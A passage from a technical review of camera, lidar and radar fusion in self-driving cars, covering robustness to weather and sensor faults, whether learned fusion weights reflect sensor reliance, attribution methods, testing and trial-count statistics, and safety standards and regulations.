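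| Sun glare, level 5 | 18.7 | 54.3 | 56.3 | 59.4 |
| Night, level 5 | 2.0 | 56.3 | 62.1 | 63.6 |
| Snow, level 4 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 7.0 | 12.1 |

Grace-BEV led BEVFusion in all 25 combinations of weather and severity, but it already led by 1.4 points on clean data. Its 1.5-point lead at night, when only the images were degraded, therefore shows almost no added robustness. Its leads of 6.6 points in rain and 5.4 in fog, which degraded both camera and lidar, are more convincing evidence of robustness. In snow, Grace-BEV recovered only to the level of the lidar-only detector.

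*MambaFusion* (2026), a network trained with a dropout probability of 0.15, also had more trouble with snow than with missing data. It kept at least 99% of its score when simulated faults thinned out, cut away or scrambled lidar points, and it beat an earlier network, RoboFusion, by 5 to 6 points in those tests. In simulated snow, it scored 1.9 points below RoboFusion. The paper attributes this to snow degrading both sensors.

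Training on faults that affect several sensors at once can help. When Berens trained the lidar-radar network on many faults, its average AP rose by 146% with both sensors disturbed and by 93% with only the lidar disturbed. However, the tests used the same kinds of fault as the training.

Most of these studies simulate their weather. MoME was the best of the networks compared in real rain, at 72.2%, but at night it scored 43.0%, behind GraphBEV's 45.1%. Those scenes came from nuScenes, whose training data also include rain and darkness, so they do not test unfamiliar conditions. The table records what each study tested:

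| Study | Failures in training | Cases tested | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues (Grace-BEV) | loss of either sensor | same fault, new faults, both sensors | simulated |
| Park, Kim and colleagues (MoME) | loss of either sensor | same fault, new faults, both sensors | simulated fog, snow and glare; real rain and night |
| Essl and colleagues (SB-BEVFusion) | loss of either sensor | same fault, new faults | simulated fog, cameras only |
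| *SARFusion* | "degradation or dropout", not specified further | both sensors; unclear whether the faults were new | simulated |
| Berens | seven kinds of fault | same fault, greater severity, both sensors | simulated |
| Bijelic, Muench and colleagues | none; mixed pairs of clean images | new faults, both channels | none; artificial noise and blur |
| *MambaFusion* | loss of a sensor | new faults, both sensors | simulated |
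| *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* | none | new faults, both sensors | simulated |
| Bijelic, Mannan and colleagues | none | new faults | simulated and real |

### Written rules in the same four cases

A written rule for a fault that engineers have foreseen needs no training examples, but the car must be able to recognise the fault. Zhang and colleagues' control experiment gives some idea of how well simple rules work. With α fixed at 0.5, Grace-BEV averaged 35.5% over five sensor failures. A formula based on the density of lidar points raised this to 45.1%, and the learned router reached 48.9%. The formula gave about 70% of the router's improvement.

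When a foreseen fault becomes more severe, how well the filter copes depends on how engineers wrote the rule. If they set the lidar's stated error from measurements in light fog, that figure will be too small in dense fog, and the filter will give the lidar too much weight. A formula that raises the stated error as the lidar returns fewer points will at least reduce that weight, but its accuracy is unknown outside the conditions in which engineers measured it.

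Object-level fusion should help most when a fault is unforeseen. No rule reduces the faulty sensor's weight, but the fault does not change how the other sensors' detectors process their data. Berens tested this by merging the object lists of separate lidar and radar detectors with a written rule that reduces overlapping boxes to one. Without fault training, disturbing one sensor generally lowered AP only to about what the other sensor achieved alone, which was 0.44 for lidar and 0.36 for radar. The network that combined the points directly did better on undisturbed data, but false lidar points reduced its average AP to 0.03.

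Averaged over all the faults, including those that disturbed both sensors, the merged lists still did slightly worse than the network that combined the points directly. They scored 0.25 against the network's 0.30 without fault training, and at best 0.52 against 0.58 with it. Separate processing therefore limited how far the score fell when one sensor failed, but it did not protect better against faults absent from training in general. Even when only one sensor is faulty, its detector can add ghost objects to the merged list or shift a real object too little for a validation gate to reject it.

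If both sensors deteriorate, separate processing helps much less. Both object lists become less complete, and a Kalman filter will underestimate the uncertainty if its error figures aren't updated. Engineers can write a rule that slows the car when both detectors lose objects they had been tracking, but neither a rule nor a router can recover an object that no longer appears in either sensor's data.

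## Whether learned weights can be read as statements of trust

Routers and learned gates compute weights that engineers can display while a car drives. If the lidar's weight drops when snow begins, engineers might naturally conclude that the network now relies less on the lidar. *Weather-Conditioned Branch Routing for Robust LiDAR-Radar 3D Object Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws this conclusion about its own router, whose lidar branch had a weight of 37.9% in normal weather and 17.3% in heavy snow. The paper calls the fusion process "transparent" and the shifting weights a "built-in diagnostic tool" for developers.

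If learned weights can be read as statements of trust, learned fusion is much easier to inspect than its critics think. But a displayed weight differs from sensor reliance, which is how far the output changes when a sensor's data change.

### A router that responds to the weather

The network has one branch for lidar data, one for radar data and a fused branch that starts from the lidar features and adds information from nearby radar features. A front camera helps the router recognise the weather but supplies no features to the detector. The router combines the image with a text description of the scene and with averages of the lidar and radar features. A small network and a softmax then turn the result into three weights for the whole scene:

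| Scene | Lidar branch | Fused branch | Radar branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal weather | 37.9% | 49.5% | 12.6% |
| Heavy snow | 17.3% | 62.1% | 20.6% |

Each row describes a single scene. Li and colleagues illustrate the router with five example scenes but don't report average weights for the K-Radar test set, so the paper doesn't show how typical these two scenes are.

The average weights are likely to differ somewhat between kinds of weather because the router is trained to make them differ. One penalty applies whenever the average weights for two kinds of weather are less than 0.12 apart, and another discourages variation within one kind. Neither penalty depends on which sensor gains weight, so a router that gave the lidar more weight in snow would satisfy both equally well. The direction of the shift is therefore better evidence of trust than the fact that the weights shift.

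Detection may not depend much on these differences. At a 3D IoU of 0.5, average precision (AP) for cars was 43.5% with the full network and 43.0% without the diversity penalties and a loss that trains the router to classify the weather. Li and colleagues don't report the weights for the version without these terms, which would show how the router behaves when trained only for detection. Oddly, removing just one of the two terms cut AP to 30.2% or 27.5%, depending on the term.

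Li and colleagues also write that the shift "aligns perfectly with sensor physics". In the snow scene, the radar branch has a slightly higher weight than the lidar branch. In their own results, however, a lidar-only detector beat a radar-only one in heavy snow on three of four measures, scoring 24.6% against 6.4% on the strictest.

### A second path for the lidar

The lidar also reaches the detector through the fused branch. The router's weights produce two blocks of features, which the network places side by side:

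- radar block = (w_radar + w_fused) × radar features
- lidar block = w_lidar × lidar features + w_fused × fused features

Each fused feature is a lidar feature plus a gated amount of radar information, so the lidar and fused branches both carry lidar data. If the gate let no radar through, the two branches would carry the same information, and the lidar's total weight would be w_lidar + w_fused. That sum falls by less than a tenth, from 87.4% in the normal scene to 79.4% in heavy snow, while the displayed lidar weight falls by more than half.

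The multiplier on the radar block rises from 62.1% to 82.7%, so the network does shift towards radar in these two scenes, but it increases radar's weight much more than it reduces lidar's.

Zhang and colleagues warn against reading Grace-BEV's mixing coefficient as a calibrated estimate of the lidar's reliability, and their measurements show why. The coefficient averages 0.81 on clean data and about 0.49 when the lidar returns no points. A value of 0.49 would make no sense as a degree of trust in a lidar that returns nothing. It could be reasonable as a mixing weight, because the best mixture of image features may include some of the version that normally uses lidar.

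Even as a mixture, 0.49 is hard to interpret. Without lidar, the mAP was 24.1% with the coefficient fixed at 0.5 and 32.8% when the router chose it. The router receives only lidar features, so an empty point cloud should give nearly the same coefficient in every scene. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why a difference of about 0.01 would matter so much. When they degraded the lidar in stages, the coefficient generally fell, but its values for clean and badly corrupted data overlapped substantially, so a single value can't show whether the lidar is working.

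### Weight and contribution

Suppose a network multiplies lidar features of size 20 by a weight of 0.1 and camera features of size 1 by a weight of 0.9, then adds the results. The lidar contributes 2.0 and the camera 0.9. A display of the weights would show the camera with nine times the lidar's weight, although the lidar contributes more than twice as much to the sum.

Features are lists of numbers, so they also have a direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, take this into account with the formula

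contribution = weight × (size of the features / size of the sum) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the features and the weighted sum. The contributions add up to 1. For the lidar and camera above, they would be:

| Directions of the two sets of features | Size of the sum | Lidar's contribution | Camera's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 2.9 | 69% | 31% |
| At right angles | 2.2 | 83% | 17% |
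| Opposite | 1.1 | 182% | −82% |

In the bottom row, the camera cancels part of the lidar's signal, which a weight of 0.9 does not reveal.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the formula on four language models, which use the same kind of attention as the fusion networks described earlier. They deleted the pieces of text that each measure ranked as most or least important and recorded how much the models' predictions worsened. Raw attention weights were the worst guide to importance. Multiplying them by feature size, as *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed, worked better, and including direction worked best.

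*Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) examines models that answer questions about pictures. In one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B, about four small patches of each picture received 66% of the attention given to the image, but removing the cause of that attention left 99% of the answers unchanged. In the Gemma-4 models, patches with similarly high weights supplied information that the model used, so a high weight meant different things in different networks.

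Layers after the weighting can also undo it. If a later layer multiplies the lidar features by 10, a weight of 0.1 has no net effect. A fixed multiplier would still let engineers compare weights between scenes, so a change in a weight is more informative than its level. But the features also change between scenes. Suppose snow lowers the lidar's weight from 0.4 to 0.2 while false points increase the size of its features from 5 to 15. The lidar's contribution then rises from 2.0 to 3.0, even though its displayed weight falls.

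### The wider dispute over attention

Researchers in language processing have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a network's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained networks to classify texts and answer questions, then compared the attention on each word with other measures of its importance. The agreement was usually weak. For film reviews, the rank correlation with one of these measures was about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention step.

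Jain and Wallace searched for different attention weights that would give the same answer. One network rated a film review as negative while giving a high weight to the word "waste". When they moved the attention to other words, including "was", the rating hardly changed. They concluded that a picture of the weights can't be used to identify the words responsible for a rating.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention weights explain a prediction depends on what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace had changed the weights separately for each text, without finding a trained network that would produce them. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained networks to produce misleading weights consistently, the weights could not be made to differ as much from the originals. They also gave the original weights to a simpler network that processed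 each word without its neighbours. Its F1 for detecting diabetes in medical records was 75% with these weights and 40% with equal weights, so the original weights did contain information about which words mattered.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether accuracy falls when all the attention weights are fixed at the same value. It hardly fell on two sets of news articles, and they argue that attention can't explain a result that can be reached without it. Essl and colleagues in effect ran the same test for driving by comparing attention with a fixed average, and the two performed almost equally well.

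Both sides accept that a weight needs testing before anyone relies on it. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) questions why anyone would use attention at all to find out which inputs mattered, when other methods exist for that purpose.

### Removing a sensor, and sharing out the credit

Removing one sensor's data and running the network again measures that sensor's effect through every path and later layer, but the result can mislead when two sensors can replace each other. If either one is enough to detect a car, removing one at a time doesn't change the detection, so both appear useless.

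Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this by averaging over the orders in which the sensors could join. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) describes the version in which each sensor type is a player and the payoff is predictive performance. If v is the score with a given set of sensors, the lidar's value in a camera-lidar network is

φ_lidar = ½ [v(lidar) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(camera)]

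Zhang and colleagues' mAP scores are enough to calculate this for three networks, assuming a score of zero with no sensors:

| Network | Both sensors | Lidar alone | Cameras alone | Lidar's share of the score | Cameras' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 56.2 | 0.0 | 92% | 8% |
| Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 63.6 | 32.8 | 73% | 27% |
| CMT | 69.7 | 61.0 | 37.8 | 67% | 33% |

The networks score similarly with both sensors but use them very differently. These shares describe performance over a whole dataset, so to examine one missed pedestrian, an engineer could instead use the network's confidence in that pedestrian as the payoff.

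The number of runs doubles with each added sensor. Two sensor types require four runs and three require eight, but treating all twelve sensors on a nuScenes car separately would require 4,096. The result also depends on what replaces the missing data. A network that has never trained on black images may perform poorly when given one, so the score can fall for reasons other than lost information. An image from another scene looks normal but does not match the lidar data.

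*Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for driving networks that needs less computation. The method runs the network once and records how each nonlinear step behaved, such as whether an activation was on or off. It then holds those steps fixed, which makes the network linear, and passes each sensor's data through separately. This splits the output into a part from each sensor and a remainder that belongs to neither.

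The earlier one-cell example, f = max(0, c + l − 1), shows how the methods differ. With the camera feature c and the lidar feature l both at 0.6, the output is 0.2:

| Method | Camera | Lidar | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one sensor | 0.2 | 0.2 | – |
| Shapley value | 0.1 | 0.1 | – |
| Layer-wise decomposition | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1.0 |

Removing either sensor shows that the output requires both. The Shapley value divides the output between them, and the decomposition shows how much each adds before the threshold of 1 is subtracted.

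Park, Park and colleagues tested their method on networks that detect vehicles in nuScenes. When they replaced the radar data with data from an unrelated scene, the part attributed to radar had a correlation of only 0.05 with the original, while the part attributed to the camera was unchanged, with a correlation of 1.00. With ordinary Shapley-style attribution, the camera part's correlation was 0.69.

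The perfect score shows that the method separates the sensors, but not that it predicts what the real network would do with different radar data. The method keeps the nonlinear steps fixed from the original scene, so replacing the radar data could not have changed the camera part. The remainder contains interactions between sensors, and the researchers found that it could detect vehicles to some extent by itself. In networks with attention, some terms multiply one sensor's features by another's, and the method can't fully assign those terms to either sensor.

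### Stated reliability and measured error

A statement of trust should be testable. If a radar's stated error is 1 metre, engineers can check it against the radar's measured error. If a detector gives 1,000 detections a confidence of 0.8, about 800 of them should be real objects. A gate value of 0.2 does not imply any particular error or success rate, so no measurement can show that it is wrong.

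Shim and Li (2018), in *Optimized Gated Deep Learning Architectures for Sensor Fusion*, observed that the input with the largest weight was not always the most important. Their alternative network multiplies each input's own weight by a weight for its group. They tested it on predicting a car's driving mode from five signals, including engine speed and changes in heading.

When noise was added to the heading signal, its combined weight fell by 69%. But the combined weight of the gyroscope signal, which was in the same group and had no added noise, fell by 68%. From these weights, an engineer could tell that something in the group was wrong but not which signal.

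One remedy is to tie the weight to a measured error during training. *Robust Deep Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion using Fusion Weight Regularization and Target Learning* (Shim, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) gives each sensor its own small predictor and penalises the network when a sensor's weight does not match that predictor's performance. This gives the weight a clearer meaning, but differences in feature size can still make a sensor's real influence differ from its weight.

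Cao and colleagues estimate sensor reliability outside the network. They use records of camera and lidar detections to map each sensor's expected recall in every grid cell. The estimates depend only on distance, direction and the density of lidar points. If the camera's recall on the map is 0.8 in some region and the camera finds only 350 of 500 objects there, the map is wrong about that region. But Cao and colleagues mainly test whether the map improves detection, and do not report how closely its estimates match the recall measured in new scenes.

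When they add the map to BEVFusion, it influences the final weights but does not determine them. Each sensor's weight is proportional to

exp(learned score) × (recall from the map)^λ

where the learned score comes from the sensor's features and λ is also learned. Suppose the map gives the camera 0.8 and the lidar 0.4, λ is 1, and the learned scores are 0 and 2. The lidar's weight is then 0.79, although the map rates the camera as twice as reliable.

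Using the map's values directly as weights raised BEVFusion's mAP from 68.5% to 69.2%, and adding the learned scores raised it to 69.6%. The version with readable weights scored only 0.4 points lower, though the layers after the weighting were still learned.

The map does not account for light or weather, which is a serious gap. For the pedestrian at night, it would give the same estimate of the camera's recall as at noon. It also covers only missed objects, not false detections.

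### Written rules by the same standard

Unlike learned weights, the weights in a Kalman filter show how much the fused estimate actually relies on each sensor. If the radar's weight is 0.96, moving its reading by 1 metre moves the fused range by 0.96 metres, as long as the reading stays within the validation gate. The filter calculates the weight from error figures that engineers can check.

Those figures can still be wrong, as they were for the knocked radar, whose weight would have misled an engineer. But measurements could expose the mistake, which is an advantage over a learned gate.

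Human-readable trust rules may also be unreliable. Cao and colleagues condensed their records into a short table of such rules. One is to trust the camera for pedestrians and traffic cones with fewer than five lidar points, but the camera alone found only 54% to 67% of the objects that fit this description. The best rule, which predicts low confidence for objects more than 50 metres away with fewer than five points, held for 91% of such objects.

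Conditions also interact. In Cao and colleagues' analysis, the interaction between distance and point count was larger than the whole effect of viewing direction. Engineers who set a threshold for each independently would miss this interaction.

### Reading, predicting and diagnosing

How well people can inspect a fusion system depends on how well they can read what it does, predict what it will do and diagnose its failures. A system can do well on one and badly on another.

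Readable rules can still produce behaviour that is hard to predict. In the example of the two cars, the filter accepts radar ranges between about 40 and 60 metres. A reading of 39.9 metres leaves the fused range at 50 metres, but a reading of 40.1 metres moves it to 40.5, so a 20-centimetre difference in the radar data changes the output by 9.5 metres. An engineer can calculate this jump in advance for one gate, but thirty rules that can each be on or off have more than a billion combinations. Uber's engineers missed a fatal combination before the Tempe crash.

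A learned fuser is harder to predict than a hand-engineered one, because nobody can work out its response to a new scene without running it. Engineers can test it on many scenes and faults, but good average performance does not rule out a failure in the next scene.

Learned fusion has the most room to improve in diagnosis. If the car saved its sensor data, engineers can replay a failure, remove or swap one sensor at a time and force a gate to a chosen value, as Zhang and colleagues did with Grace-BEV. These experiments can identify the sensor or part of the network responsible, but usually not a particular coefficient that an engineer could correct.

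To repair a hand-engineered system, engineers can change one written rule without changing the others, though they still have to check the effects, whereas retraining a network can change all of its coefficients at once. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same network eight times from different random starting points, its attention weights for some medical records differed considerably from run to run. An engineer who has learned what a network's weights usually look like may therefore have to relearn them after the next update.

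## What testing would justify trust in learned weights

Engineers can't check a learned weight by reading it, so they have to test the fused output in enough conditions, and with enough trials, to decide where the car may drive itself. They can't base that decision on a single average score.

### How an average hides fog

Suppose 1% of the pedestrians a car meets are in fog. Fuser A detects 95% of pedestrians in clear air and 40% in fog, and fuser B detects 94% in both. A's average is 0.99 × 95 + 0.01 × 40, or 94.45%, so A beats B on a benchmark. The table shows the misses per 100,000 pedestrians:

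| Condition | Pedestrians | Missed by A | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 99,000 | 4,950 | 5,940 |
| Fog | 1,000 | 600 | 60 |
| Total | 100,000 | 5,550 | 6,000 |

A misses 450 fewer people overall but ten times as many in fog. Its average stays higher as long as fog makes up less than 1/55 (about 1.8%) of the cases, so the ranking depends on how much fog the test set contains. Snow does not affect a nuScenes score because the dataset has no snow.

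Misses in fog are also more dangerous than misses in clear air. Detection is usually scored on single frames, but a car captures many frames of the same pedestrian. If misses were independent between frames, a detector with 95% recall would miss the pedestrian in five consecutive frames about once in 3 million times. With 40% recall, it would do so 8% of the time, and probably more often in practice, because the fog that hides someone in one frame is still there in the next.

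A better score on clean data is some evidence of a better score in bad conditions. Xie and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two across 33 networks. But networks with higher clean scores did not necessarily keep a larger share of their score under corruption, so engineers still have to measure each condition separately.

### A sequence of tests

No one test covers every way in which a fuser can misjudge its sensors. A reasonable sequence has seven steps:

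| Step | Can reveal | Can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove each sensor in turn | dependence on one sensor | how the fuser handles partial faults |
| 2. Degrade each sensor gradually | the severity at which fusion becomes worse than one sensor alone | whether real frost or fog degrades the data in the same way |
| 3. Feed contradictory data that look normal sensor by sensor | which sensor prevails, and whether the output shows the conflict | how often such conflicts happen on the road |
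| 4. Degrade two sensors together | failures that the healthy sensor normally covers up | combinations that nobody thought of |
| 5. Check the stated uncertainty in each condition | overconfidence in rare conditions | anything about objects the fuser never reported |
| 6. Run the complete driving system in closed loop | whether perception errors lead to dangerous driving | which part of the network caused them |
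| 7. Repeat everything after each retraining | new failures in conditions that used to work | failures outside the test set |

A fuser tested with one sensor removed should do no worse than the remaining sensor alone. This rule, from the 2022 benchmark, is a sensible pass mark. Without lidar, BEVFusion fails and Grace-BEV narrowly passes.

When engineers degrade a sensor gradually, they should also record when the car's monitor raises an alarm. If fusion becomes worse than lidar alone at severity 3 but the alarm comes at severity 4, the car will drive on bad estimates without warning between those levels. Some faults are easy for a monitor to miss. Xie and colleagues found that motion blur significantly lowered detection scores but hardly changed the distribution of pixel values, so a monitor that tracked only brightness and contrast would probably miss it.

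For the contradiction test, engineers could take a recording of a pedestrian crossing a street and replace the lidar data with a sweep of the same street when it was empty. Each sensor would still pass its own health check. They could then do the reverse, with a person in the lidar data and an empty street in the image. The test should also include smaller contradictions. Rotating the lidar data by 1 degree moves an object 50 metres away by about 0.9 metres, and delaying it by 0.2 seconds moves an object approaching at 20 metres per second by 4 metres. The fuser can't always determine which sensor is right, but its confidence should fall or its stated error should grow, so that the planner can slow down. If neither happens, attribution methods can help locate the cause.

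People may also interfere with sensors deliberately. Tests with random faults are weak evidence that a system can withstand someone looking for the worst case, so developers need separate security testing.

Degrading two sensors at once requires many tests. With 16 camera faults and 8 lidar faults, there are 128 pairs, and five levels of severity for each fault make 3,200 combinations. Most of these will rarely occur, so engineers can begin with pairs that share a cause, such as low sun, sleet or a bump that knocks both sensors out of position.

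Averages can also hide errors in a fuser's confidence. Suppose a fuser gives its detections a confidence of 0.9, and 91% of them are real in clear air but only 40% in fog. If 1% of the detections come from fog, 90.5% of all detections are real, and the fuser looks almost perfectly calibrated. Engineers therefore need enough detections from each condition to check it separately. With about 400 independent detections, they can measure a rate near 90% to within 3 percentage points.

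### What sensor faults do to a complete car

In a closed-loop test, the car's actions change what its sensors record next. If the software brakes late, the pedestrian is closer in the next frame. This matters because the same missed detection may be harmless at 80 metres and fatal at 15.

In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on Apollo, the Chinese company Baidu's self-driving software. Apollo processes camera and lidar data in separate networks and then merges the results, so the study is about fault testing in general, not learned weights in particular.

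The FADE method has 16 models of camera faults and 8 of lidar faults. Seven of the camera faults and four of the lidar faults are damage or malfunction, such as a cracked lens or lost laser beams. The rest come from the surroundings, such as mud, mist or another car's lidar.

FADE runs each simulated scenario twice, with and without the fault, and counts a violation only if the car without the fault drove safely. This rules out scenarios that Apollo would have handled badly anyway. A genetic algorithm then adjusts the fault, for example the position and size of a blockage. It keeps the versions that most reduce the estimated time to a collision or push the car furthest from its normal path. The researchers used 100 scenarios for each fault and repeated the whole experiment ten times. The table gives the average number of violations for some of the faults:

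| Fault | Camera | Lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Changed angle | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Changed position | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |
| Cracked lens | 34.2 | – |
| Covered lens | 25.8 | – |
| Snow on the lens | 22.6 | – |
| Mist on the lens | 0.2 | – |
| Rain, snow or mud on the lidar | – | 85.8 |
| Electromagnetic interference | – | 87.4 |
| Lost laser beams | – | 60.8 |

Apollo was almost unaffected by a misaligned camera but could hardly tolerate a misaligned lidar. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo takes distances from the lidar and uses the camera mainly to classify objects. A rotated lidar still produces a dense, clean point cloud, so a monitor that only counted points would not detect the misalignment.

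Apollo relied on the camera alone to read traffic lights. When a fault tinted the image red, Apollo mistook green lights for red and stopped. When the tint was yellow, it mistook yellow lights for green and drove through.

Tian and colleagues also combined faults with a common cause. Strong light on both sensors significantly increased violations. Rain on both sensors caused 38.7 violations, fewer than the 85.8 caused by rain, snow or mud on the lidar alone. The simulated rain was presumably a milder fault than the mixture, so it is hard to tell how much degrading the second sensor mattered.

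The researchers then tried to reproduce some of the violations with a real vehicle running Apollo. They covered part of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, turned or moved the lidar, and shone a bright flashlight at both sensors. They used cardboard boxes in place of other road users. On average, 60% to 62% of the selected violations recurred with the camera faults, 80% to 82% with the lidar faults, and 92% with strong light on both sensors.

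FADE searches for versions of a fault that cause violations, so its counts aren't failure rates. Tian and colleagues found fewer violations when they chose the versions at random. The counts also combine collisions with much less severe violations, such as failing to reach the destination. A car that detected its broken lidar and parked safely at the roadside would therefore fail the test, but anyone deciding whether to release the system has to count that stop as a success.

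Tian and colleagues suggest that Apollo performs better with an ageing lidar because it can gradually shift weight to other sensors. Their experiment does not test this explanation, because it injects the wear into single scenarios and does not measure Apollo's weights.

### How many foggy encounters are enough

Suppose a fuser fails with probability p in each independent trial. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

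(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3 and the bound is about 3/n. To support a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 fog encounters, a developer therefore needs about 300,000 such encounters without a failure. With one failure, the number rises to about 474,000, and with two, to about 630,000.

A fuser that meets the limit can still fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 200,000, it has a 22% chance of getting through 300,000 encounters without a failure. At 1 in a million, the chance is 74%.

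If a car comes close to two pedestrians an hour and drives in fog 1% of the time, it encounters a pedestrian in fog about once every 50 hours. Collecting 300,000 of these encounters takes 15 million hours, or about 11 months for 3,000 cars driving 15 hours a day.

The trials also have to be independent, and 300,000 frames from one foggy morning amount to far fewer than 300,000 independent trials. If trials come in groups of m with correlation ρ within each group, a rough correction is to divide the number of trials, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For example, if each foggy drive supplies 50 encounters with a correlation of 0.1, 300,000 encounters count as only about 51,000 independent trials, and the bound becomes 1 in 17,000.

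Retraining makes this worse because, strictly speaking, the count starts again with every new set of weights. Replaying recorded encounters through the new network is a fair test of detection if nobody used the recordings to train the network or choose between versions. Once engineers have retrained the network to fix a failure, the recording of that failure is no longer a fresh trial, but it still belongs in the test set as a check that the fault hasn't come back.

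Developers can run fewer trials by testing where failures are likely. Suppose 1% of fog encounters are in dense fog, and the fuser fails only there. Its failure rate across all fog is then below 1 in 100,000 if its rate in dense fog is below 1 in 1,000, which developers can show with 3,000 failure-free trials in dense fog. Testing across all fog would take a hundred times as many trials, but this saving depends entirely on the assumption that the fuser never fails in light fog.

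### What simulation can add

Simulation can supply dense fog on demand and repeat a scenario with only one thing changed, as FADE did. It also lets a developer test collisions without hurting anyone. Waymo generates purely synthetic camera and lidar data for its simulator and can change the weather or time of day in a real scene with a written prompt.

Simulated fog has to affect the fuser the same way real fog does, even if it doesn't look real to people. Engineers can check this by recording a scene in real fog, simulating the same scene, and comparing which objects the fuser misses and the confidence it assigns to the rest. Equal average scores aren't enough, because the fuser could miss different objects in the two versions.

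Engineers also need to know how often the simulator passes a case that would fail on the road:

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real failure and simulated pass)

A million simulated encounters without a failure put the simulated failure rate below 1 in 300,000. The real failure rate could be higher, because a system can pass a test in simulation and fail the same test in reality. Measuring how often this happens requires matched pairs of real and simulated tests. If it happens in none of 300 pairs, its rate is only known to be below 1%, so the real failure rate is only known to be below about 1%. Simulation therefore can't support a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 without some other reason to trust it at that level. Simulated failures are still useful because engineers can reproduce each one on a test track.

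In FADE's physical tests, Tian and colleagues selected simulated failures and found that most were real. They did not test simulated passes to see how many would fail on a real road, although wrongly passing a system is the more important error for a release.

Waymo's simulator may also share errors with the software it tests. According to Waymo, the same foundation model underlies the driving software, the simulator and the "Critic", the software that grades the driving. If that model represents fog incorrectly, the simulator could produce unrealistic fog, the driving software could handle it, and the Critic could grade the driving as good. This would be a common-cause failure in the testing itself. Real driving provides a partial check, and Waymo itself considers simulation no substitute for its driverless miles.

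### What standards and regulations require

The industry's safety standards specify what evidence developers should produce, but do not set a minimum recall in fog. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a lidar that stops transmitting. ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. A typical case is a working camera that can't see a pedestrian in fog. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) connects ISO 21448 directly to the rare conditions that cause problems for perception and planning.

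ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles, including whether training and test data cover the conditions in which the car will drive. UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. For a learned fuser, the developer would have to explain in the safety case why the tested conditions and number of trials are sufficient.

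A newer document, ISO/TS 5083, gives guidance on designing and testing self-driving cars at Level 3, where a person must take over when asked, and Level 4, where nobody has to. It exempts systems that were already in development when it was published. BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025) lists the document as current.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022, last amended in March 2026) sets binding EU rules for fully automated vehicles. Its definition of operational safety covers missed and false detections, fog, rain and sunlight. Manufacturers must describe how they chose normal, critical and failure scenarios, and the regulation's examples of critical conditions include heavy rain and low sun glaring into cameras. Permitted responses include a lower top speed and a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which brings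 the car to a safe stop.

The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as an "overall level of risk" higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The reference to comparable situations suggests comparing the car in fog with a human driver in fog, but a developer could read "overall" as permission to average the risk in fog with the risk in clear weather.

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted two matching sets of rules for automated driving. *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026) explains that UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, such as EU members and Japan. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries including the United States, China and Canada, and has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

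Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the new rules were expected to take effect within about a month, but a United Nations notice dated 30 July (2026) gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both sets of rules require the car to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", and manufacturers have to show this with simulation, track tests and real driving. They must also show that their simulations are credible, and they must keep reporting on safety after release. The car must avoid collisions with objects that matter for safety and fall back to a safe manoeuvre when necessary.

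According to Sandhu and colleagues, the rules assume that the software won't learn in the car in a way that changes its driving. Under that assumption, a learned fusion system keeps the coefficients the developer tested, though its attention weights and gates can still change from scene to scene.

The UN rules for automated vehicles don't favour any type of fusion. The safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir calls them "technology neutral" in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). According to the meeting reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring after release than on fixed tests with pass marks. A regulator can therefore ask for a test with contradictory sensor data, but the rules don't set a required score for it.

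The UN groups are still working on some of the hardest questions. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins as unresolved in a separate discussion about replacing physical tests with virtual ones. The agenda for a working group meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026 includes end-to-end systems.

China has gone further than the UN text with a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 3 car must stop, preferably at the roadside, if the person in it doesn't take over when asked. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will accept comments until July 2027.

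### The same tests for written rules

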